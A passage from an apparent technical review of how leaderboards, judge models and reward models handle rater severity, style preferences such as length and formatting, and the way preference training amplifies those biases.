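In SciArena, an extra standard deviation of citation diversity raised a response's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points on average, while an extra standard deviation in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. A second dataset, with 169 comparisons judged by people with doctoral-level training, showed the same pattern for citations. But an extra standard deviation of length raised the chance of winning by 21.4 points in the second dataset, while the SciArena estimate was −1.2 points and was compatible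 with no effect. A length weight can therefore carry over poorly from one group of expert raters to another, although the datasets also used different questions and language models, and any of these differences could have caused the gap.

### Rankings for individual users

If tastes differ enough, each user should have a different ranking of language models. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated separate rankings of up to 20 models for the 115 most active users in an early Arena dataset, each of whom had cast at least 25 votes. They compared these rankings with the overall one, first using Elo, a chess system that updates ratings after every result, and then using the Bradley–Terry model.

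The average rank correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. The researchers conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. But a correlation below 1 isn't evidence of different tastes until we know how low it would be if all users had the same tastes.

The users wrote 59 prompts on average, so with 20 models and one vote per prompt, each model appears in about six of a user's votes. Six votes give an estimate of a model's strength with a standard error of about 0.8 logits, even if its opponents are equally strong and their strengths are known. Suppose the models' true strengths have a standard deviation of 0.6 logits, or about 100 leaderboard points. By this rough calculation, if everyone had identical tastes, an average user's ranking would correlate at about 0.6 with the true one, and the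 ranking of a user with only 25 votes at about 0.4.

The Elo result is therefore not far from what noise alone could produce. The Bradley–Terry result is much lower, but it comes from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. Bradley–Terry may instead be less stable when a user has cast so few votes that some models win every comparison or can't be compared with the rest, even indirectly. If the users' tastes were unrelated to the overall ranking, the Elo result should have shown that too.

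The researchers' confidence intervals show how precisely the study measured the average correlation across users, not how reliable each user's ranking is. A better check for real differences in taste would split each user's votes into random halves, rank the models from each half, and test whether the two halves agree with each other more than either agrees with other users' votes. Even if they do, the rankings may differ because some users mostly ask about programming and others mostly ask for stories, not because they prefer different styles.

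Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of their prompts. For Elo, this cut the average error by 35% compared with predicting the same ratings for everyone. But they tested on only 18 users and used those same users to choose the settings of their neural networks, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

### Error to remove or preference to respect

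In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat disagreement over style as a legitimate difference in what people want, not a mistake to correct. They examined two datasets with several raters per pair and found opposing preferences in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, after leaving out cases in which everyone had only a slight preference or none. They then read samples of these pairs and labelled the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair.

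| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, the prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Sensible people might disagree about which is better, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes by raters.

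The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses, which can't establish that those were the actual causes. If one answer is seven times as long as the other, length will look like a plausible cause even if the raters disagreed for some other reason or chose carelessly. Chance alone can also produce plenty of disagreement. If two raters with identical tastes each independently have a 62% chance of choosing the first response, they will disagree in 47% of comparisons. The evidence would be stronger if the raters who favoured the short answer about necklaces also favoured short answers to other prompts.

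Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think developers should check whether raters' choices reflect real preferences before tailoring models to individual raters. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They draw on decades of survey research showing that people give answers even when they have no opinion, or make one up from whatever seems important at the time. They recommend repeating some items in later sessions, changing the wording and randomising the order. They would discount choices that change under these tests and treat stable ones as real preferences. They accept that many choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse response are genuine.

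In their own analysis, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The effect on judgments of style could be smaller or larger. The new verdicts are also not necessarily better, since the remaining raters may hold different views from the ones removed.

Raters can also be consistent and still be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. The remedy then is clearer instructions. For citations, Hou and colleagues similarly recommend clear criteria, along with tools that show the relevant passage in each source, because even experts may judge citations by quick rules of thumb. A rater who prefers fewer citations may want text that is easier to read, or may not want to check the sources.

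Treating the majority's taste as the standard has risks too. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one response is correct but terse and the other is polished but contains a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers the correct response 62% of the time, and two generalists each prefer it 15% of the time. When their votes are pooled, the correct response wins 31% of the time, and collecting more votes makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

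Their statistical model gives each judge a consistency factor and a separate pattern of departures from the shared ranking, so it can show that the expert disagrees. Estimating those departures takes many comparisons from each judge, which arenas rarely have. The model also can't determine who is right. Its shared ranking is the average of the panel's preferences, so the response with the bug still ranks first.

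A stable preference isn't necessarily a matter of taste, because a rater who always mistakes a confident tone for accuracy will make the same choices next week. A more direct test would show raters the same pair again with the errors in each response marked. Raters who then abandon the long answer had probably taken its length as a sign of good content. Those who still prefer it, knowing that the short answer is just as accurate and complete, have a taste for long answers, which isn't an error to correct.

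## Comparing the models and the claims their rankings support

If the same raters choose between pairs of responses and also score single responses, an analyst can fit one model to all their judgments. The analyst can then estimate rater severity from the scores and position effects from the choices, because choices contain no information about severity and single scores contain none about position.

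### A joint model of scores and choices

The joint model puts the terms from the earlier formulas together. If response A is on the left and response B is on the right,

log-odds of choosing A = *γ* × [*θ*(A) − *θ*(B) + (*w* + *t*) × (*s*(A) − *s*(B))] + *p*

If the rater scores A on its own,

log-odds of *k* over *k* − 1 = *γ* × [*θ*(A) + (*w* + *t*) × *s*(A) − *ρ* − *τₖ*]

The only new symbol is *p*, the rater's preference for the left-hand response. As before, *s* is the amount of a style feature, *w* its average weight, *t* the rater's taste, *γ* their consistency, *ρ* their severity and *τₖ* the threshold of score *k*. A response's quality, *θ*, has the same value in both formulas.

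Suppose the plain answer about employers has a quality of 1.0, the bulleted one has a quality of 0.3, and the average weight for bullets is 0.9. A rater with a taste of +0.3, a consistency of 1 and no position preference chooses the bulleted answer 62% of the time. An otherwise identical rater with a taste of −0.9 doesn't care about bullets and chooses the bulleted answer 33% of the time. If that second rater also has a consistency of 0.5 and favors the answer on the left by 0.2 logits, the figure rises to 46% when the bulleted answer is on the left.

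| Term | What pairwise choices identify | What graded scores identify |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Differences between responses | Differences, and a level relative to the panel's average severity |
| Average style weight | Nothing without style rewrites or an added assumption | Nothing without style rewrites or an added assumption |
| Taste | Differences between raters | Differences between raters |
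| Consistency | Differences between raters | Differences between raters |
| Position | The preference, if the sides vary | Nothing |
| Severity | Nothing, unless raters can reject both responses | Differences between raters, if they share responses or get them at random |
| Thresholds | Nothing, unless there are ties or strength labels | The spacing of the scores |

The average style weight is the hardest term to estimate. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that pairwise choices can't determine this weight if every response has its own quality, because changes in the qualities can always offset a change in the weight, as in the regression on graded scores. They checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from judge models by moving the weight up to one logit in either direction and refitting the qualities each time. The fit never got worse. Collecting 26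 times as many comparisons didn't help determine the weight.

Leaderboards can determine a weight for style from their votes only because they assign one strength to each language model rather than a separate quality to each response. This assumes that when a model writes a longer response than usual, the content is no better or worse than usual.

Differences in raters' taste for a style feature are easier to estimate than the average weight they give it. For example, the data can show that Anna likes bullet points more than Ben does, even if they can't show how much either likes them.

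Xu, Zeng and colleagues solved the problem by writing each answer in a terse and an elaborate version and assigning both the same quality. When a judge compares the two versions, quality cancels out, leaving only style and position. With 40 such answers, moving the style weight by up to a logit lowered the log-likelihood by about 173. A drop of about 2 is normally enough to rule out a value.

| | Many-facet Rasch model | Style-adjusted Bradley–Terry model | Joint model |
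|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Graded scores from raters who share responses or get them at random | Pairwise choices, with style features that vary within each language model | Scores and choices from identified raters, plus style rewrites |
| What it removes | Severity and criterion difficulty | The estimated average effect of the measured features | Severity, position, and measured style, including differences in taste |
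| What stays inside "quality" | All the style appeal that raters share | Unmeasured style and errors that raters share | Unmeasured style and errors that raters share |
| Typical failure | Groups of raters with no responses in common | Subtracting useful content that comes with length | Too few judgments per rater, so that penalties or prior assumptions determine the estimates |

The joint model also assumes that raters judge the same quality in both tasks. If they are told to score accuracy but to choose the better answer overall, the fitted quality will be a blend of accuracy and overall quality. Raters may also be more consistent when comparing than when scoring, as the experts on Chinese paintings seemed to be, so estimating consistency separately for each task is safer.

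Statisticians have combined scores with comparisons before. *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (Pearce, 2022) analysed scores and partial rankings from a panel that reviewed grant applications. But according to *Modeling Preferences* (2023), that model can't handle pairwise comparisons or judges who see different sets of items, both of which are common in work on language models.

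### A joint fit to MT-Bench

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) fits a model of this kind to judgments by GPT-4, which both compared and scored responses in MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. The formula for comparisons includes terms for position, length and a preference for models from the judge's own company. The formula for scores is a many-facet Rasch model. Both formulas use the same ability for each language model, and the fit gives equal weight to the two kinds of data.

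| Effect | Estimate in logits | Printed 95% interval | Result in an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being shown first | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 | First response wins 46% |
| One standard deviation of extra length | +0.163 | +0.058 to +0.268 | Longer response wins 54% |
| Same company as the judge | +0.411 | None | Same company's response wins 60% |

The printed interval for position, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, although the paper treats the preference for the second response as confirmed. The plus sign is probably a misprint for a minus sign, which would make the interval exclude zero. The estimate lies midway between −0.253 and −0.076, just as the estimate for length lies midway between the ends of its interval.

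The same-company estimate has a deeper problem if GPT-4 was the only judge. The data then can't separate GPT-4's preference for OpenAI's models from those models' abilities, as with the emoji that only model D used, so the estimate depends on the researchers' penalty on large coefficients. Using several judges from different companies could solve this. The paper reports that position preference varies "across judges", but it names no judge other than GPT-4. It also reports that the correction raised the estimated abilities of models from the judge's own company, although removing a bias in their favour should have lowered them.

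The corrected ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with a plain Bradley–Terry ranking, so the two put about 90% of model pairs in the same order. MT-Bench has no true ranking of the models, so the disagreement over the other 10% doesn't show which method is better. Some of that disagreement may come from the graded scores, which a plain Bradley–Terry model doesn't use.

Katoch and colleagues also simulated 30 models whose true ranking was known. They used six tournament designs, with graded scores making up 10%, 50% or 90% of the data, and ran each combination 50 times. In almost every setting, the joint model recovered the true order from fewer judgments than win rates or average scores did. Its advantage was largest when the schedule was uneven. In that case, the simpler methods ranked the models much less accurately even with the most data.

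However, win rates are a weak baseline in an uneven tournament because they ignore the strength of a model's opponents. A plain Bradley–Terry model corrects for opponent strength without any bias terms, so the simulations don't show how much of the gain came from modelling bias or from combining scores with choices.

The researchers also decided to weight scores and choices equally rather than estimate the weights. If the two measure slightly different things, a different weighting could change the ranking. Katoch and colleagues acknowledge that correcting for known biases doesn't establish that the adjusted ability measures what evaluators care about.

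### Linking judge models to human raters

Judge models are much cheaper than people, so a project may want to use them to extend a small set of human judgments. Cong and colleagues fitted separate many-facet models to their human raters and judge models, which leaves the two groups on separate scales. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, connect the scales with a framework called Bridge:

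judge model's score = *m* × human score + *d* × style feature

Both scores are latent. The number *m* measures how strongly the judge model follows human preferences, and *d* measures how much more it rewards the feature than humans do. The researchers get the probability that the judge model gives each verdict, either from its output probabilities or by asking it 50 times, and convert these probabilities into a latent score. They then find the values of *m* and *d* that best predict human verdicts on the same responses. The method works for both graded scores and pairwise choices.

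An analysis using Bridge compared six judge models with human voters on a sample of 5,000 Arena prompts. All six judges favoured bold text more than the voters did, by 0.25 to 0.77 logits per standard deviation, and favoured length less, by 0.54 to 2.05. A value of zero would mean only that a judge favoured a feature as much as the voters did, so these figures can't show whether people favour long responses too much.

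The result for length seems to conflict with length-controlled AlpacaEval, where removing some of a judge model's preference for length improved the match with Arena. Maia Polo and colleagues found the same negative estimate for GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's judge. They suggest the results differ because Bridge compares individual responses and AlpacaEval compares whole leaderboards.

Random mistakes by the judge models could also produce the result. If a judge gives length the same weight as people do but often misjudges content, the length part of its score will predict human choices better than the content part. Bridge has no term for random mistakes, so it would give length extra weight when predicting the human verdicts, making it appear that the judge undervalues length. If so, the weakest judges should show the largest gaps, and GPT-4.1-nano's estimate of −2.05 is much further from zero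 than GPT-4.1's −0.54.

Maia Polo and colleagues describe their estimates as associations and name a misspecified model as the main limitation. Prediction depends less on the model being exactly right. Trained on between 20 and 320 human judgments, with no style features, Bridge brought the judge models' predictions closer to the human verdicts. A project could use Bridge to estimate how people would have voted, but not to determine whether those votes would have been right.

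### A study that could estimate every term

Arena's voters cast fewer than four votes each on average, so a study of the full joint model would need a paid panel. If 100 raters each made 200 choices and gave 60 graded scores, at three minutes per judgment, the work would take 13 hours per rater, or 1,300 hours in total.

| Task | Number per rater | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compare responses from different language models | 130 | Differences in quality, and consistency |
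| Compare two styles of the same response | 40 | Average style weight and taste |
| Repeat earlier choices two weeks later | 30 | Noise, position preference and lasting tastes |
| Score single responses | 60 | Severity and thresholds |

Every judgment needs a rater identifier. At least three raters should score each response, and all 100 should score the same 20 benchmark responses, so that every rater is linked to the others by shared responses. With 60 scores per rater, the standard error of a rater's severity would be about a quarter of a logit, which is small compared with the range of 2.49 logits among the five raters of chatbot safety. Half the panel should score first and half should compare first, because familiarity with the responses may affect whichever task comes second.

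The software should randomly choose which side each response appears on. Half of the repeated comparisons should keep the original sides and half should swap them. The rate at which raters change their preferred response without a swap measures noise. If they change it more often after a swap, the excess comes from position preference. Some repeats should use the style rewrites, to show whether a person who preferred bullet points two weeks ago still does.

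The style rewrites need an independent check that their content is the same. With forty comparisons from a rater, the standard error of that rater's weight for one feature would be about 0.3 logits. That is precise enough to identify raters with strong feelings about tables or emoji, but not to measure small differences in how much raters like bold text. The panel's average weight would have a standard error of 0.1 logits or less.

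The study should test several kinds of rewrite. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it always chose an answer with empty but authoritative-sounding elaboration over a terse one with the same content, yet it marked down obvious filler. A study that used only filler could wrongly conclude that length has no appeal. The study should also compare some rewrites with another model's response, because padding may be easier to notice next to the original.

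Finally, experts who haven't seen the votes should check the claims in a random sample of responses. They should see plain text so that formatting can't influence them. The analyst can then test whether adjusted or unadjusted quality better predicts correctness.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues propose a similar test, which applies a style adjustment only if the adjusted results agree with a few trusted verdicts at least as well as the unadjusted ones do. In 6,000 trials with judge models on 60 sets of answers, the test never allowed a harmful adjustment when it used ten or more trusted verdicts. With 40 verdicts, it allowed a helpful adjustment only 59% of the time. Such a test matters because adjustment can make results worse. In a collection of summaries where longer ones had higher human scores, adjusting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

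The analyst should keep only the terms that the data support. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends comparing how well models with and without a term predict judgments that were not used to fit them. It also shows how a model can explain disagreement. In one simulated example, a standard agreement statistic was below zero because the human graders consistently scored higher than the judge models. Removing each grader's average shift raised agreement substantially.

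### Clinicians' preferences and safety

An external check can change the conclusions even when the raters are experts. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 pairwise choices that more than 736 clinicians made between answers from 13 language models. Clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy, and the researchers counted −1 and −2 as failures.

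| Model | Place by preference | Strength in logits | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1st | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2nd | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 3rd | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11th | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12th | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

Clinicians liked the top two models about equally. GPT-OSS led by 0.09 logits, which means it would win 52% of the time against the second-place model, and the intervals for their strengths overlap. But GPT-OSS's answers failed on harmlessness two and a half times as often as the second-place model's. The 11th-place model also had far fewer harmlessness failures than GPT-OSS. Across the twelve models with data on both preference and harmlessness failures, the rank correlation between the two is close to zero, although one of the paper's charts gives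 −0.64.

Each specialty chose which models to test, so the models did not all answer the same questions. GPT-OSS may have been given harder cases than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The failure rates therefore don't show which model is safer, and Elhassan and colleagues caution against reading them that way.

The individual votes are better evidence, because the same clinician chose between two answers and scored both. In about 5,160 comparisons, the chosen answer had the lower accuracy score 2.1% of the time and the lower harmlessness score 4.0% of the time. The two answers tied on harmlessness in another 42.0% of votes, so the chosen answer scored no higher on harmlessness in 46.0%. If both answers are equally safe, a clinician has to choose on other grounds.

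So clinicians rarely preferred an answer they considered more harmful, but many of their choices contained no information about harm. Contradictions may have been rare partly because of a halo effect, with clinicians giving higher safety scores to the answers they liked.

Elhassan and colleagues also compared how well two sets of features predict the choices. On a measure where higher is better, accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588. The researchers call the second set surface features, but an incomplete medical answer can omit a warning the patient needs. All the features together, including refusals and advice to seek care, scored only 0.731, so the two sets overlap heavily. The scores therefore don't show that clinicians put presentation ahead of safety.

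The study's adjusted ranking reverses a vote when the clinician gave the rejected answer a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy. On the figures above, this affects at most about 6% of the votes with scores. The adjustment makes the ranking more consistent with the clinicians' scores, but the ranking still mixes safety with everything else they liked. Failure rates on a common set of cases would measure safety more directly. Adjusting for style wouldn't help measure safety, because a dangerous dose is just as dangerous in a short, plain answer.

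### Matching rankings to claims

| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| People using this arena choose A's responses over B's more often | Raw ranking |
| They would choose A more often in a contest at equal length and formatting | Style-adjusted ranking |
| A panel of average severity would give A higher scores | Many-facet Rasch model |
| A is correct or safe more often | Outside checks on the same tasks |
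| A particular user would prefer A | Enough of that user's own choices |

A raw ranking applies to the people who voted and the prompts they wrote, and both can change. When Arena began counting votes from converted one-model chats in May 2026, it noted that these chats contain longer and harder prompts and more coding. A model that is good at coding could therefore rise in the ranking even if neither the model nor any voter's preferences changed.

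A "raw" ranking should mean one that is unadjusted for style. It should still correct for position if models don't appear equally often on the left and right, because the side a response appears on is not a property of the model. Arena's website uses "raw rank" differently, to mean a model's place when all the scores are put in order without ties. Arena shows this alongside a "rank spread", the best and worst places compatible with the margins of error.

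A style-adjusted ranking describes how models would compare if their responses were equal in measured style. It doesn't predict what would happen if a developer shortened a model's responses, because that depends on what the developer cuts.

Neither ranking supports a claim about correctness on its own. In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that uses outside evidence. AI search agents check the factual claims in a sample of responses and estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The response with the higher average estimate wins a "factuality battle", and a larger gap produces a larger win. Arena then fits one Bradley–Terry strength per model to the human votes and factuality battles together, with a default weight of 25% on factuality.

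The agents had checked over two million claims by launch. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between human preference and factuality. As the weight on factuality increased, OpenAI's models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level. Arena distinguishes this method from style control, explaining that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do". The concern is that style might hide errors, and checking claims is a direct way to look for them.

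The method still measures only part of correctness. It counts false claims but not missing ones, and a simple average gives a wrong birthday the same weight as a wrong drug dose. A response with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false, so a model can avoid losing on factuality by saying little. The 25% weight is a judgment about how much factuality should matter. If A leads B by 0.4 logits on preference and trails by 0.4 on factuality, the combined ranking puts A ahead by roughly 0.2. The combined figure doesn't predict how people will vote or which model makes fewer false claims, so readers also need the two separate results.

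### Publishing both rankings

The main argument for publishing both a raw and a style-adjusted ranking is that readers have different uses for them. Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use will see its answers with their formatting, so the raw ranking is the better guide. A company that displays answers as plain text in a small box may learn more from the adjusted one. Li and colleagues also argue that publishing both lets readers see the effects of style and content separately, although the adjusted ranking isolates content only if the style weight is right.

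When style control moves a model by dozens of places, as it did with GPT-5.3 on Compar:IA, the model's rank depends heavily on a disputed assumption. Readers can see this only if the leaderboard publishes rankings both with and without style control.

Publishing both the raw and adjusted rankings also makes them harder to exploit. Developers can gain from padding that voters like if only the raw ranking counts, and may gain from cutting responses too far if only the adjusted ranking does. Suppose the formula attributes 0.3 logits of A's raw score to its extra length, but shortening A's responses to the length of B's would lose almost no votes. A's developer could then shorten them and gain nearly 0.3 logits in the adjusted ranking.

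One objection to publishing both rankings is that developers will advertise whichever places their models higher, but readers can check the other one. A more serious objection is that there is no single adjusted ranking, because a model's place depends on which features the adjustment covers, as Claude 3 Opus's did on Arena. Labelling the two rankings "raw" and "style-controlled" can lead readers to think the second has removed the effect of style altogether.

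Small differences between the rankings may also be noise. To test this, Sunkavalli ranked judge models by their agreement with human essay markers, before and after correcting for severity. The correction reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, and random corrections could easily have produced reversals of up to 0.107.

Despite these objections, both rankings are worth publishing, but they need better labels. "What voters chose" and "Predicted choices at equal length and formatting" would be clearer names than "raw" and "style-controlled". The leaderboard should list the features in the adjustment, with their weights and units, and give a margin of error for each model's change in score. To estimate that margin, the analyst should draw many random samples from the votes, fit both ranking models to each sample, and record how much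 the difference between the two scores varies. Comparing the scores' separate intervals isn't enough, because both scores come from the same votes.

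## Consequences for reward models

A biased reward model changes the answers people get, because developers train language models to earn high rewards. Training therefore reinforces any preference the reward model has learned from its raters, including a preference for longer answers.

### The pairwise loss

A reward model gives each response a number, its reward. Training on choices minimises a loss, a measure of how badly the rewards predict what raters chose. For one pair,

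loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + e^−(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)))

where *r* is the reward. If the chosen response has a reward 0.5 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.47. If its reward is 0.5 lower, the loss is 0.97. Each training step widens the gap in favour of the chosen response, and the push is stronger when the prediction was worse. If 62% of raters choose A over B, the pushes in the two directions balance at a gap of about 0.49, just as in a Bradley–Terry fit.

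In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved that this loss recovers a rater's preferences up to a constant if the rater chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula and there is enough data. The loss does not distinguish between good and bad reasons for a preference.

Severity cancels because one rater judges both responses. Anything else that affects every response to a prompt equally also cancels, such as the rater's annoyance at the question. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state while rating could distort a reward model. A bad mood that lowers the rater's impression of both responses equally would cancel, but fatigue that makes the rater skim and judge by layout would not.

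When raters are inconsistent, the differences in reward between responses shrink, just as the gaps in a Bradley–Terry fit do. If they all shrink by the same proportion, the order of the responses doesn't change. But raters may judge some qualities more consistently than others. If they can see at a glance which answer has headings but often misjudge which is correct, the reward for correctness shrinks while the reward for headings does not.

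When raters share a taste for a style, the reward model learns that taste as if it were quality. It gives the bulleted answer about employers a reward 0.5 higher than the plain one, even though the bulleted answer has worse content. When raters' tastes differ, the model averages them, because it fits the mean of the individual raters' win probabilities, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls the pooled win probability. With the 60% of raters who like bullets and the 40% who don't, the model learns a weight of 0.36 for bullets, which no individual rater has.

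### Where severity returns

Rater severity matters when a reward model learns from scores for single responses. If a project assigns responses to raters at random, differences in severity only add noise. If strict raters score most of the answers to legal questions, the reward model learns to give legal answers lower rewards. That does little harm, because all answers to the same legal question lose the same amount. Severity does harm when strict raters score most of one language model's responses. If that model opens every answer with a summary, the reward model may learn to penalize opening summaries.

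Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have the same weakness. A developer might pair a response that one user approved with a response to the same prompt that another user rejected. In the earlier example, where a lenient rater judged the worse response and a strict rater judged the better one, the worse response was the approved one in 82% of such pairs. Training on these pairs with the pairwise loss would lead the reward model to score the worse response 1.5 logits higher.

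Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrected for severity after training. He took a reward model and fitted a line for each rater:

score = slope × reward + offset

Raj used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored responses from 0 to 100, and fitted a line relating scores to reward for each of 1,394 raters. A strict rater's line has a low offset, and its slope is the number of points the rater adds for each unit of reward. Many raters had given few scores, so he pulled each estimate towards the average, more strongly when the estimate was less certain. For example, if offsets typically vary by 10 points between raters, and one rater's estimated offset is 20 points below average with a standard error of 10, the adjusted estimate is 10 points below average.

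| Lines used to predict new scores | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| One line for all raters | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines pulled towards the average | 23.33 |

The last method reduced the error by 8.58%. Correcting only the offsets reduced it by 7.46%, and Raj found that this part of the gain appears even when the rewards contain no information about the responses. Most of the improvement therefore comes from knowing that some people habitually give higher scores.

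Raters don't have to judge the same responses for this method to work, because it uses the reward model's score as the measure of quality. But this means errors in the reward model can be mistaken for differences in rater severity. If the model underrates poems, for example, a rater who mostly asks for poems will seem lenient.

The reward model ordered 68.34% of pairs correctly both before and after the correction, because moving or stretching one rater's scale doesn't change which of two responses scores higher. Raj also relabelled the training pairs with corrected rewards and trained new language models on them. This raised accuracy on pairs from unseen users by 12.9 percentage points for one model and 8.8 for another. Some of this gain may come from replacing human choices with the reward model's, since the correction doesn't change the order within a rater's pair.

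Pulling raters towards the average improved predictions for 71.9% of them and worsened predictions for 28.1%. The method changes the estimates most for people with few ratings, so if members of a minority contribute little data, it may discard real differences in how they use the scale. Group averages cannot replace individual estimates, because only one of six personal characteristics, gender, had a detectable relation to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

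### Why a reward model can relearn style

A natural way to remove style is to copy the leaderboards by adding a length term to the pairwise formula, fitting it together with the rewards, and dropping it afterwards. This works on a leaderboard only because each language model has one strength for all its responses.

A reward model takes the text as input, so its "quality" output can depend on length even when the model has a separate length term. Suppose each standard deviation of length adds 0.4 logits to the preference for a response. The length term could account for all 0.4, or for 0.1 while the "quality" output accounts for the other 0.3. Both versions predict the choices equally well, but in the second, dropping the length term leaves three quarters of the length effect in the reward.

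The developer therefore needs a further constraint, such as fixing the length term in advance or penalising any correlation between the quality output and length. Style rewrites can also help, because the original and the rewritten response have the same content.

### How training amplifies a preference

Even a small leftover preference for length matters, because training a language model amplifies it. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that the new one doesn't abandon everything it had learned. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best compromise:

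new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(reward / *β*)

Here *β* is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%.

Suppose *β* is 0.1 and the reward rises by 0.4 for each standard deviation of length, about the weight that Fradkin and colleagues estimated for an average Arena voter. Let *z* be a response's length in standard deviations from the original average. If length is normally distributed and independent of the other rewards, the original probabilities are proportional to e^(−*z*²/2), and the reward multiplies them by e^(0.4*z*/0.1) = e^(4*z*). The product is proportional to e^(−(*z* − 4)²/2), a normal distribution centred at 4, so the average length rises by four standard deviations.

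If the original responses averaged 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, the new ones would average 700. The original model would write a response that long about once in 30,000 attempts. Yet a reward difference of 0.4 means the longer response wins only 60% of votes.

Real training may stop well before this optimum, lengths aren't exactly normal, and the reward for length may level off. The formula also amplifies rewards for good content, so raising *β* to 0.4 would limit the shift in length to one standard deviation but would also limit what the model learns about content. *ODIN* (2024), a study of length in reward models, found that a stronger penalty prevented excessive length but also kept the model close to its original version and lowered its win score.

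The size of the rewards matters as well as their order. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving *β*. Inconsistent raters weaken the training by shrinking the gaps between the rewards for different responses, and a method that exaggerates those gaps strengthens it.

Differences in raters' tastes also become a more serious problem. If a reward model learns a weight of 0.36 per standard deviation of bullet points, the same calculation gives an increase of 3.6 standard deviations in bullet points. The raters who dislike bullet points, with a weight of −0.5, would then prefer the original amount of formatting 86% of the time.

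### Length-regularized direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on pairs. It turns the formula above around, so that a response's reward depends on how much more probable the response has become:

reward = *β* × log(new probability / original probability) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels within a pair, and the rest goes into the pairwise loss.

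*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) found that DPO strongly amplified small length differences in human preference data. The answers that humans preferred were on average 5% longer than those they rejected in a dialogue dataset, and 8% longer in a summary dataset. Models trained on these data with ordinary DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

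Their remedy starts by subtracting a charge of *α* for each token from the reward that the language model tries to maximise. Working through the same derivation adds a length term to the predicted choice:

log-odds of the chosen response = difference in DPO rewards + *α* × (chosen length − rejected length)

Suppose *α* is 0.01 and the chosen response is 50 tokens longer. Before training, the DPO rewards are equal, so the length term alone gives the chosen response a 62% chance of winning. The loss then pushes the model towards that response with a strength of 0.38 instead of the usual 0.5. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the strength is 0.62. The model learns more from choices that length can't explain.

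The developer sets *α* in advance, so the network can't absorb part of the length term, as it could in the example above. But the method doesn't determine how much of the preference for length the developer should remove. If longer responses are better because they contain more, a large *α* teaches the model to leave things out.

Park and colleagues tested small, 2.8-billion-parameter models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the ones humans had preferred. At the same *β*, adding the length term shortened answers considerably without significantly changing win rates. Models trained with the length term and a weak penalty for departing from the original model wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models with a strong penalty, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. These win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, and the paper includes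 no new human comparisons.

In the same study, a reward could look unbiased on the training data and still favour longer answers later. Length had little or no correlation with the DPO reward on the original pairs, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers written by the trained models, even with the length term.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also changed the DPO loss and reported better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

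### A reward model with two outputs

*ODIN* keeps a separate reward model but gives it two outputs, one for quality and one for length. The pairwise loss uses their sum, so together they have to explain the raters' choices. Three additions keep them apart:

- A penalty on any correlation between the quality output and length.
- A bonus for correlation between the length output and length.
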